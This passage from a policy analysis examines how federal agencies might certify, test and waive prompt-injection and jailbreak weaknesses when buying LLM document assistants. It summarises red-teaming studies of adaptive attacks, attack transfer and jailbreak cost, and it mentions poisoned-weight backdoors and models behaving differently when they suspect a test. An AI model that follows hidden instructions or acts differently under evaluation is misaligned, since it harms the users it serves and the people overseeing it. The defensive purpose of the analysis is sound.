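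The comparison is weaker than it looks because web developers can reliably keep commands separate from data, while a language model receives its instructions and the case file as one stream of text, which the application's developers can't fully separate. NVIDIA argues more convincingly that an entry recording a weakness common to all models gives users nothing to act on. CAISI found that models differ greatly in how often attacks succeed, but a CVE entry isn't designed to record a success rate.

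NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training. Such a model can have a specific backdoor in a specific file of weights, and users can remove the danger by deleting the file. The CVE rules also let issuers treat products with backdoors as vulnerable. A register of poisoned models could therefore meet all four conditions, if someone discovers the backdoors.

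Much of the CVE Program's recent work on AI is about software flaws that people find with AI. The July 2026 forum was about the growing number of these flaws, and the program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies issue identifiers for flaws that their systems discover. This work should make the list of ordinary defects longer and more useful, including for the software around a model, but it won't give an agency a list of ways to fool the model.

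### Lists of attack types

There are finite lists for AI security, but most of them list kinds of attack or weakness instead of defects in products.

| List | What an entry describes | What an agency can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | One flaw in a named product | Look up the product and, where possible, the version |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | A type of weakness found in many products | Ask how the supplier avoids it |
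| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | A broad category of risk | Review the product's design |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique that attackers use | Plan an attack test |
| NIST AI 100-2 | A class of attack, with its goals and the access it needs | Define the terms in a contract |

These lists are short because their entries are general. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists prompt injection as a single item in its top ten, and that item covers every hidden instruction anyone could write. ATLAS is more detailed, with 84 techniques by February 2026, including newer ones such as publishing a poisoned tool for AI agents to use. It will keep growing as attackers invent more.

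Sorting is difficult even at this level. The CWE has an entry for products that build prompts in which the model cannot distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. Its guidance warns that jailbreaks and instructions hidden in outside documents may have a different root cause, as CIRCL shows, so the line in the case file might belong under another entry.

These lists are more useful for planning an attack test than for certifying that a product has no defects. For the document assistant, the agency might choose ten techniques from ATLAS and leave out those that apply only to image recognition or to models it will never train. That list would be finite and easy to check for gaps, but each technique would have a measured success rate instead of a patch.

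## Whether model weaknesses can be fixed, and what a passed test shows

Suppose testers fool the document assistant with 40 case files that contain hidden instructions. The supplier trains the model on those files and others like them. The testers then send the same 40 files again, and none fools it. The supplier may have removed the weakness, or it may only have taught the model to recognize those 40 files. Somebody has to attack the retrained model in new ways to find out which.

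### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks got through, but developers usually test with a fixed collection of old attacks or with general-purpose attack software not adjusted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues instead chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defense. In some of these methods, software proposed an attack and used the system's response to improve the next attempt. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

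| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Also trains on attacks, but against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
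| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

These rates show how often the attackers ended up with an attack that worked, not how often a single try worked.

Meta SecAlign is the closest match to the supplier's repair of the document assistant. A standard set of old attacks reportedly succeeded against it only 2% of the time, so a buyer who ran only those attacks would have thought the problem nearly solved. Training had taught the model to resist the attacks it had seen, but very little of that resistance carried over to new ones. According to Nasr and colleagues, image recognition models gained real resistance only when developers kept generating new attacks during training, and only to the kinds of attack they generated.

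Automated testing also missed attacks that people found. On a subset of the tasks, the search software succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded every time. An agency that relies only on a scanning tool would therefore probably overestimate how secure its assistant is.

The attackers in this study had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, their software had access to the filter's confidence scores. A stranger who mails a file to an agency has neither advantage. Nasr and colleagues weren't trying to measure how hard each defense was to beat, and they accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results are strong evidence that a defense can do well against old attacks and fail against a new one, but much weaker evidence about how many real attackers would get through.

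### How far attacks carry over between models

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that the competition tested 22 leading models in 44 simulated settings. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that could look up patients' records but was not allowed to disclose them to other patients. The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every behavior the contestants targeted.

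Dividing successes by attempts gives a rate of about 3.4%. Zou and colleagues give 12.7% because they divide by the number of user sessions, and one session can include many attempts. Either number fairly describes the same competition, so a contract that sets a maximum success rate has to define an attempt. Their rate was 27.1% when contestants hid instructions in material the agent read, and 5.7% when they typed to the agent directly. The higher rate is more relevant to the document assistant because it mainly reads other people's files.

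Zou and colleagues then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, as CAISI also found in another contest. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. The researchers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, two of which (Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini) had not been in the competition. One attack was enough to produce between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviors, depending on the model, and ten attacks were enough to produce nearly all of them on most models. These rates are high partly because the researchers picked attacks that had already worked somewhere, but an attacker can also choose attacks this way.

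Some attacks worked on different tasks with hardly any changes. One template worked for 58% of the forbidden behaviors on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B when an attacker changed only the harmful request inserted into it. A supplier that blocks the template for one task may therefore leave it working for others.

### What newer models have gained

The 2025 rates are out of date for the best models. Gray Swan turned the competition's attacks into a benchmark, and Anthropic included results from it in its April 2026 system card, a developer's description of a model and its tests. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the card, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, and the rate was still close to zero after 100 attempts. Single attempts succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and about 14% against Claude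 Sonnet 4.6, both earlier models. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

Nasr and colleagues warn about near-zero success rates against collected attacks, so tests with adaptive attackers are more informative. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the June card, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on the new model in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Testers made 200 attempts in each scenario. Memorizing old attacks can't by itself explain this drop, so the improvement seems real.

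A buyer should still check what the 0.41% measures. If it is the chance that one attempt works, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the same attacker succeeds in about one scenario in 244.

Jailbreaks show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four kinds of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each apparent success was real. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

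Not every developer has made this progress. In December 2026, Gray Swan's public tracker showed attacks with injected instructions succeeding 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* on the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg. General progress therefore doesn't guarantee that the model an agency buys will resist these attacks.

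### How much effort a jailbreak takes

A success rate is less useful for comparing models if skilled attackers eventually get through all of them. UK AISI therefore also measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the experts looked for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. They found one in every system they tested, but the time needed differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

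The 40-fold increase was for requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, where developers have worked especially hard on safeguards. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI attributes such gains to targeted investment, for example in separate programs that screen conversations, rather than to models becoming more capable. He adds that resistance varies a lot between subjects, developers and kinds of access. An agency therefore can't assume that a company which made its model hard to use for biological weapons has worked as hard to stop a hidden line from removing a complaint.

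UK AISI continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. According to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, the institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar methods. At present, fixing a model usually means that the developer can stop the reported attack and make related ones harder, but can't show that the related ones are gone.

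In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold across the models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

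This finding and UK AISI's results on GPT-5.6 can both be right, although they may seem to conflict. The two groups used different methods, and UK AISI tested before launch, when OpenAI had not yet dealt with the attacks the institute found. One attacker with a certain budget can fail to break a product that another breaks within hours.

### Why prompt injection is not like SQL injection

NVIDIA compared prompt injection with SQL injection when it argued for keeping models off the CVE list. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the comparison is dangerous. In December 2025, its technical director David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison leads experienced engineers to expect a complete fix that may never come.

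SQL injection has such a fix. Suppose a website searches for a customer by name. An insecure website pastes whatever the visitor typed into a database command, and the database carries out any commands in that text. A secure website sends the command with a blank for the name and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a name even if it looks like a command. Like the patch for the PDF component, this one change stops every attack of that kind.

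A language model has no such separate place for the case file. Developers can mark the file as data or train the model to prioritize the clerk's instructions, but David C points out that these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. They make the model less likely to follow instructions in the file, but can't guarantee that it won't.

He doesn't claim to have proved that a complete fix is impossible, and someone may yet build a model that reliably keeps the two apart. The low attack success rates of 2026 don't refute him, since an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts still works. Whether such a rate is good enough depends on how much damage one successful attack can do.

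David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The designer should assume that this will happen and ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Ordinary software, which an attacker can't manipulate with a cleverly worded message, should limit those tools. He cites a rule, from an online discussion between two developers, that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. A stranger who writes to the agency can't search its archive or send mail from its accounts, so the document assistant shouldn't be able to do either while it reads the stranger's letter.

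He also advises logging what the model does, including its failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker will probably have to practice and the failures may give an early warning. He is wary of products whose sellers claim they can "stop" prompt injection, and of filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can always find other words. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is too high.

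### Designs that limit a fooled model

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that applies much of this advice. CaMeL divides the work between two models and ordinary software. Suppose a clerk asks the document assistant to summarize a case file and email the summary to her supervisor.

1. A planning model reads the clerk's request, but not the file, and writes a short program: open the file, summarize it, send the summary to the supervisor.
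2. A reading model summarizes the file. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. Before each action, it checks the agency's rules on where that information may go.

A hidden line in the file can corrupt the reading model's output, but it can't add a step that emails the file to a stranger, because the planning model wrote the steps without seeing the file. If the clerk had asked the assistant to reply to an address in the file, an attacker could have supplied that address. The software records that the address came from the file, so it can block the message or ask the clerk to confirm it.

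These restrictions make the assistant somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the restrictions. That is a modest loss for protection that doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. The loss will be larger for an assistant that has to carry out the requests in a letter than for one that only summarizes it, because nobody can plan the steps before reading the letter. The agency also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. And a clerk who has to confirm 50 messages a day may soon approve them without looking.

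CaMeL does not protect the content of the summary. A hidden line can still cause the reading model to leave out the complaint, and the software will then send the incomplete summary to the supervisor. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't cover such attacks. The agency needs another safeguard against them, such as a clerk who compares important summaries with the originals, and that takes up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

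### When a test result expires

The supplier can make a test result obsolete by changing the model. A new version may resist attacks that worked on the old one but be vulnerable to attacks the old one resisted. Models from the same company can also differ greatly. A supplier could have tested its product with Mythos Preview and then switched to Sonnet 4.6 to save money, without changing the product's name or screens. On Gray Swan's benchmark, that switch would have raised the success rate of a single attack attempt from 0.1% to about 14%.

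A change to the standing instructions can matter as much. Suppose the agency's templates contain notes on layout, and the supplier adds a line telling the assistant to follow formatting instructions it finds in documents. Clerks will like this, but it also lets an attacker present a harmful instruction as a matter of formatting. A test run before the change can't show how often such an attack works.

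New tools create harms the testers never measured. An assistant without email can't send a file to anyone, so testing it can't show how often hidden instructions would make it do so if it had email. A web search tool would also bring in text from many more strangers, any of whom could be an attacker.

A test result can become outdated without any change to the product, because attackers improve. UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 could break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The NCSC responded by advising organizations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The test measured the ability to break into networks rather than to fool models,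 but attackers can probably use the same skills to search for better hidden instructions.

The agency doesn't have to repeat a two-week test after every small update. It can save the attacks from earlier tests and rerun them automatically with little effort. If an old attack works again, the update has made the product worse. If none of them works, the agency has learned much less, because the supplier may have trained the model on those attacks. When the supplier changes the model or adds a tool, the agency needs people to look for new attacks. Restrictions outside the model need less retesting. A block on outgoing mail works the same way whichever model the supplier uses, so after an update the agency mainly has to check that the block is still on.

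Recent models also often recognize that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one evaluation. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, it may do worse in actual use than its results suggest. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for publishing very little about how large this effect is.

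### What a pass can support

Nasr and colleagues point out that testing can never prove a defense robust, because testers can only try hard to break it and fail. One successful attack shows that a product has a weakness, but a product that withstands 3,000 attacks may still have one that those attackers didn't find. How much a passed test shows therefore depends on how skilled the attackers were and how hard they tried.

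The document assistant passes the test described earlier if no more than three of 3,000 attempts succeed. If three succeed, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate may be higher because the testers may have been unlucky. Assuming the attempts are independent, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.26%. If none succeed, it can be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

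That upper limit holds only for attempts like the testers', on the product they attacked. A more skilled attacker could succeed more often, and the next version may behave differently. So a supplier shouldn't certify that the assistant "resists prompt injection". It could truthfully certify something like this: "Two experienced testers, who could submit files and read the replies but not see the code, made 3,000 attempts in two weeks against version 4.2 with email switched off. Three attempts caused the assistant to omit a material fact." The agency can check every part of that statement against the test records, and a contracting officer can see that it no longer applies once somebody switches email on.

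The agency then has to compare the attacker simulated in the test with the ones it expects. Hardly anyone would spend $14,000 to keep a complaint out of a parking appeal summary, so a product that withstands attacks costing that much is probably secure enough for a parking appeals office. A foreign intelligence service would pay that much for drawings of a missile part. An office that keeps such drawings would need a test with a much stronger attacker, and should make sure that the assistant can't send them anywhere even if an attack succeeds.

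## Whether waivers stay exceptions

If every language model sometimes obeys hidden instructions, an agency that refuses to buy any product with a known weakness can't buy a document assistant at all. If the agency allows waivers, it has to grant one for every such purchase, and the waiver becomes routine paperwork. Federal agencies' experience with two kinds of waiver suggests that officials may instead find ways to avoid needing one.

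### Waivers for connected devices

The 2020 law on connected devices, which relies on NIST standards instead of a known-defect certificate, has a waiver for devices that fall short. Under U.S. Code's *Title 15*, an agency head may not buy or use a device, or renew a contract for it, if the agency's chief information officer determines that using it would prevent compliance with the standards. The officer makes this determination while reviewing the contract. The ban covers even small purchases. The agency head may waive it if the chief information officer determines that one of three grounds applies:

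- the waiver is necessary in the interest of national security
- the agency needs the device for research
- other effective methods, suited to what the device does, keep it secure

The third ground would suit a license-plate camera that can't receive updates but sits on an isolated network. The statute lets the agency head grant waivers, but the CIO Council's *Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020*, a summary for federal technology officials, gives that power to the chief information officer.

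Under OMB's procedure, the chief information officer justifies the waiver in a signed memo, and the agency head approves it. The waiver must name the device and its permitted purposes, and it can last no more than two years.

Six agencies reported a waiver between June 2023 and June 2024, and GAO's *Internet of Things* (2024) found that none was valid. Four agencies said they had reported theirs by mistake. The Department of Agriculture had made its decision under NIST's guidance, not under the Act. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had not described the devices, produced a signed memo or recorded a legal ground. OMB hadn't checked the agencies' reports before it told a senator in December 2023 that four systems had waivers. HHS has since rescinded its waiver because the devices were no longer in use, and by July 2026 no agency had issued another, according to GAO.

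A total of zero waivers is unlikely to mean that every device meets the standards. One agency told GAO about a single system with more than 160,000 connected devices, and GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that only seven of 22 agencies had fully met OMB's rules for keeping an inventory of their devices. The ban takes effect only after a chief information officer has determined that a device doesn't meet the standards, so an agency that doesn't look closely at its devices will never need a waiver.

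### Waivers for AI

The AI waivers come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which OMB issued as memorandum M-25-21. It requires minimum practices for high-impact uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment with an independent review, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. None of these practices sets a required level of resistance to attack, so an agency doesn't need a waiver merely because its AI assistant sometimes follows hidden instructions. The record of these waivers shows how officials treat a demanding rule, but it is only indirect evidence of how they would treat a weakness that nobody can fix.

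An agency's chief AI officer can waive practices for a specific AI application but can't delegate the decision. OMB requires the officer to determine in writing, based on an assessment of that system in its context, that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to certify every year that the waiver is still valid and can revoke it at any time.

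Agencies report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with the reasons. If an agency keeps a use of AI secret, it still has to publish how many such uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

There seem to be very few waivers, though there is no reliable government-wide count. Agencies had to have the practices in place by April 3, 2026, and reporters then asked 28 of them what they had done. Most agencies' inventories didn't mention waivers, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. It had waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had classified the tool as not high-impact,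 which meant the practices didn't apply to it.

For comparison, agencies reported 445 high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories, according to Government Executive (2026).

Relief was much more common under the previous administration's version of the rule. In December 2024, agencies had 227 AI uses that affected people's rights or safety, and OMB extended the compliance deadline by up to a year for 206 of them (91%), according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. These were extensions, not waivers, and many agencies were facing such a rule for the first time. Still, the government let systems keep running when nearly all of them missed the deadline.

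### Ways around a waiver

Since 2025, agencies have had easier options than asking for a waiver. One is to decide that a use isn't high-impact. The Department of Energy did this in April 2026 for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a system that manages records. HHS classified only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'*

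Instead of seeking a waiver, an agency can call the system a pilot. OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. In July, Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a license-plate tool that had been operational since September 2025 back to pilot status, and gave no public reason. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the agency also deleted its answers about safeguards for the tool.

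An agency can also leave the work unfinished. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed five high-impact uses at the Internal Revenue Service and found that two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026).

Some reclassifications are probably right. The Department of Homeland Security explained that one visa database works as an advanced search function and isn't a principal basis for any decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that several uses of AI in evaluating job applicants probably aren't high-impact. But a waiver requires written reasons and a yearly review, while Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travelers without publishing any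 justification. If reclassifying a system takes less work than justifying a waiver, a low number of waivers doesn't show that agencies are following the rule.

The document assistant would probably never need a waiver. OMB lets agencies group tools that search, summarize and draft documents in their reports, unless a particular use is high-impact.

### Deadlines and signatures

Other rules allow a known weakness for a limited time. Under FedRAMP's traditional process, a cloud provider records each open flaw in a plan and has 30 days to fix a severe one, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 for a minor one. CMMC's conditional status gives a contractor 180 days to meet the missing requirements. CISA's 2021 directive on flaws that attackers are known to be using set default deadlines of two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones.

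These deadlines work because somebody can supply a fix. CISA adds a flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities only if the flaw has a CVE identifier and agencies have a clear action to take. A model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions has no CVE identifier, and there is no clear action that agencies can take to fix it.

The same programs also allow some weaknesses to remain. FedRAMP lets a provider keep a flaw if repairing it would break the service, but if the flaw is severe, the provider must first add protections that reduce the risk. CMMC allows an "enduring exception" for systems that can't feasibly comply, such as medical devices and test equipment. The contractor has to describe the problem in its security plan but doesn't need a plan to fix it. The enduring exception is the closest existing model for prompt injection, but it was meant for unusual equipment and would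 cover a whole market if every language model qualified.

Officials can also accept a risk without issuing a waiver. M-25-21 requires whoever accepts the risk of a high-impact use to sign for it, and OMB wants agencies to give this job to trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level". The authorization to operate is a separate decision, so a weakness can go through two sets of approvals without anyone calling either one a waiver.

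Officials below the agency head can approve waivers more quickly and usually know the system better. But their decisions are less visible, and nobody may notice when a waiver expires. At the Small Business Administration, one system's authorization expired in January 2025 and officials didn't extend it until March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA OIG Finds Cyber Risk Tracking Gaps; Agency Plans Fixes* (2026).

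### One clause, two waivers

The difference between a fixable flaw and a lasting weakness is easiest to see in the paperwork. Suppose an agency buys the document assistant under a clause modeled on S. 1691, the 2017 bill on known defects, but extended to software. The agency also adds OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications to the lists the supplier must check. Without that addition, the supplier could truthfully sign the certificate without mentioning prompt injection, because the National Vulnerability Database has no entry for the general weakness.

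The supplier has two problems to disclose. The assistant uses an outdated PDF library because the repaired version doesn't yet display some of the agency's old forms, and the model sometimes follows instructions in the files it reads. The wording below is invented, but it follows the steps in the bill.

| Step | Outdated PDF library | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | "The assistant has no weakness on the agency's lists except the one disclosed here." | "The assistant has no weakness on the agency's lists except the one disclosed here." |
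| Disclosure | "Version 3.1 of the PDF library has a flaw, listed under its CVE identifier, that lets a malformed file run an attacker's code." | "The model sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents." |
| Waiver request: mitigation | "The library runs in isolation, without network access. We will install version 3.2, which repairs the flaw, by June 30." | "We train the model to resist such instructions, and we filter suspicious text. We will keep improving both." |
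| Waiver request: justification | "Until then, an attacker who used the flaw could reach only the file that carried the attack." | "Competing products have the same weakness, and the assistant saves staff time." |
| Acceptance | "The agency accepts the risk of using the assistant with this flaw, as represented by the contractor." | "The agency accepts the risk of using the assistant with this weakness, as represented by the contractor." |

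The first waiver is useful. S. 1691 didn't require a repair date in the application, but the supplier can easily give one because the repair already exists. On July 1 the agency can check which version it has and close the waiver. A competitor that already uses version 3.2 needs no waiver, so the agency has a reason to prefer its product.

The second waiver has no repair date because nobody knows how to fix the weakness. The supplier described the weakness so broadly that the waiver also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. The description fits a hidden line of text that works once in 10,000 attempts, but it also fits one that a researcher publishes next month and that works nearly every time. The agency would therefore find it hard to argue later that it had accepted only the smaller risk.

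Any other supplier could submit the second request after changing the name at the top. Models differ greatly in how well they resist hidden instructions, but suppliers using the most and least resistant models could submit the same text. The agency head would sign the same page for each purchase and learn nothing about which product to choose.

### A waiver with limits

The agency could ask for a more specific document. Suppose the assistant has gone through the two-week test described earlier, and three of 3,000 attempts succeeded. The waiver might read:

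> For 12 months, clerks in the correspondence office may use version 4.2 of the assistant to summarize incoming letters. The assistant may read one case file at a time but may not search the archive, send messages or connect to outside addresses. A clerk must read the original letter before the office rejects a request. Two experienced testers made 3,000 attempts under these conditions, and three of those attempts caused the assistant to omit a material fact. This waiver ends early if the supplier changes the model, if anyone gives the assistant a new tool or access to more data, or if more than 1% of attempts succeed in a later test.

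This version would differ between suppliers. A supplier whose assistant failed in 420 of 3,000 attempts would have to disclose that, and the agency could reject the product or allow it only for letters that the agency's own staff wrote.

It also deals better with changes. If the supplier wants to switch models, GSA's clause requires 30 days' notice, which leaves time for another two-week test. If a researcher publishes a better attack, the supplier adds it to the test, and the waiver ends if attacks then succeed more than 1% of the time. If an administrator connects the assistant to the office email, the waiver ends at once. But the administrator may not know about the waiver, so the agency should also lock that setting.

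The limits on the assistant's data and tools matter more than the measured rate of successful attacks. If the true rate is at the 0.26% upper bound calculated earlier, someone who sends 20 letters has about a 5% chance of fooling the assistant at least once, assuming independent attempts. A more skilled attacker could succeed much more often. But even an attack that always works can't make the assistant email the archive to a stranger if other software blocks the connection. An agency that can't afford a good test should still limit the assistant's data and tools.

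Most of this waiver has some basis in existing rules.

| Part of the waiver | What existing rules or proposals contain | What the example adds |
|---|---|---|
| A named use | Waivers under the 2020 Act name the device's purposes, and M-25-21 waivers cover a specific application | A named office, task and product version |
| Limits on data and tools | The 2020 Act accepts other effective protections, and S. 1691 suggested isolating devices on the network | Limits suited to a language model |
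| Attack success rate | Nothing in either waiver process | The whole requirement |
| Expiry date | Two years at most under the 2020 Act; yearly certification under M-25-21 | A 12-month limit |
| Conditions that end it | Under M-25-21, the chief AI officer reassesses a waiver after significant changes and may revoke it | The waiver ends without anyone having to decide |

S. 1691 would also have let OMB set deadlines for removing, replacing or disconnecting very simple devices that couldn't comply. An agency could treat an AI assistant the same way and plan from the start how to do the work without it.

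One practical objection to the specific waiver is that agencies may ignore its expiry date, as the lapse at the Small Business Administration suggests. Another is that an office that depends on its assistant will press for renewal whatever the new test shows. The agency could make the waiver expire on the day it has to decide whether to extend the contract, since somebody has to look at the purchase then anyway.

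The other objection is that an agency head can't read 40 of these documents carefully every year. The agency could avoid most of them by making the conditions its ordinary requirement. It would buy a document assistant only if attacks on the product succeed less often than a stated rate in an agreed test, and only if the product can't send anything out by itself. A product that met both conditions would need no waiver, even though someone might still fool it. The agency head would then see only the unusual cases, such as an assistant that has to answer letters without a clerk.
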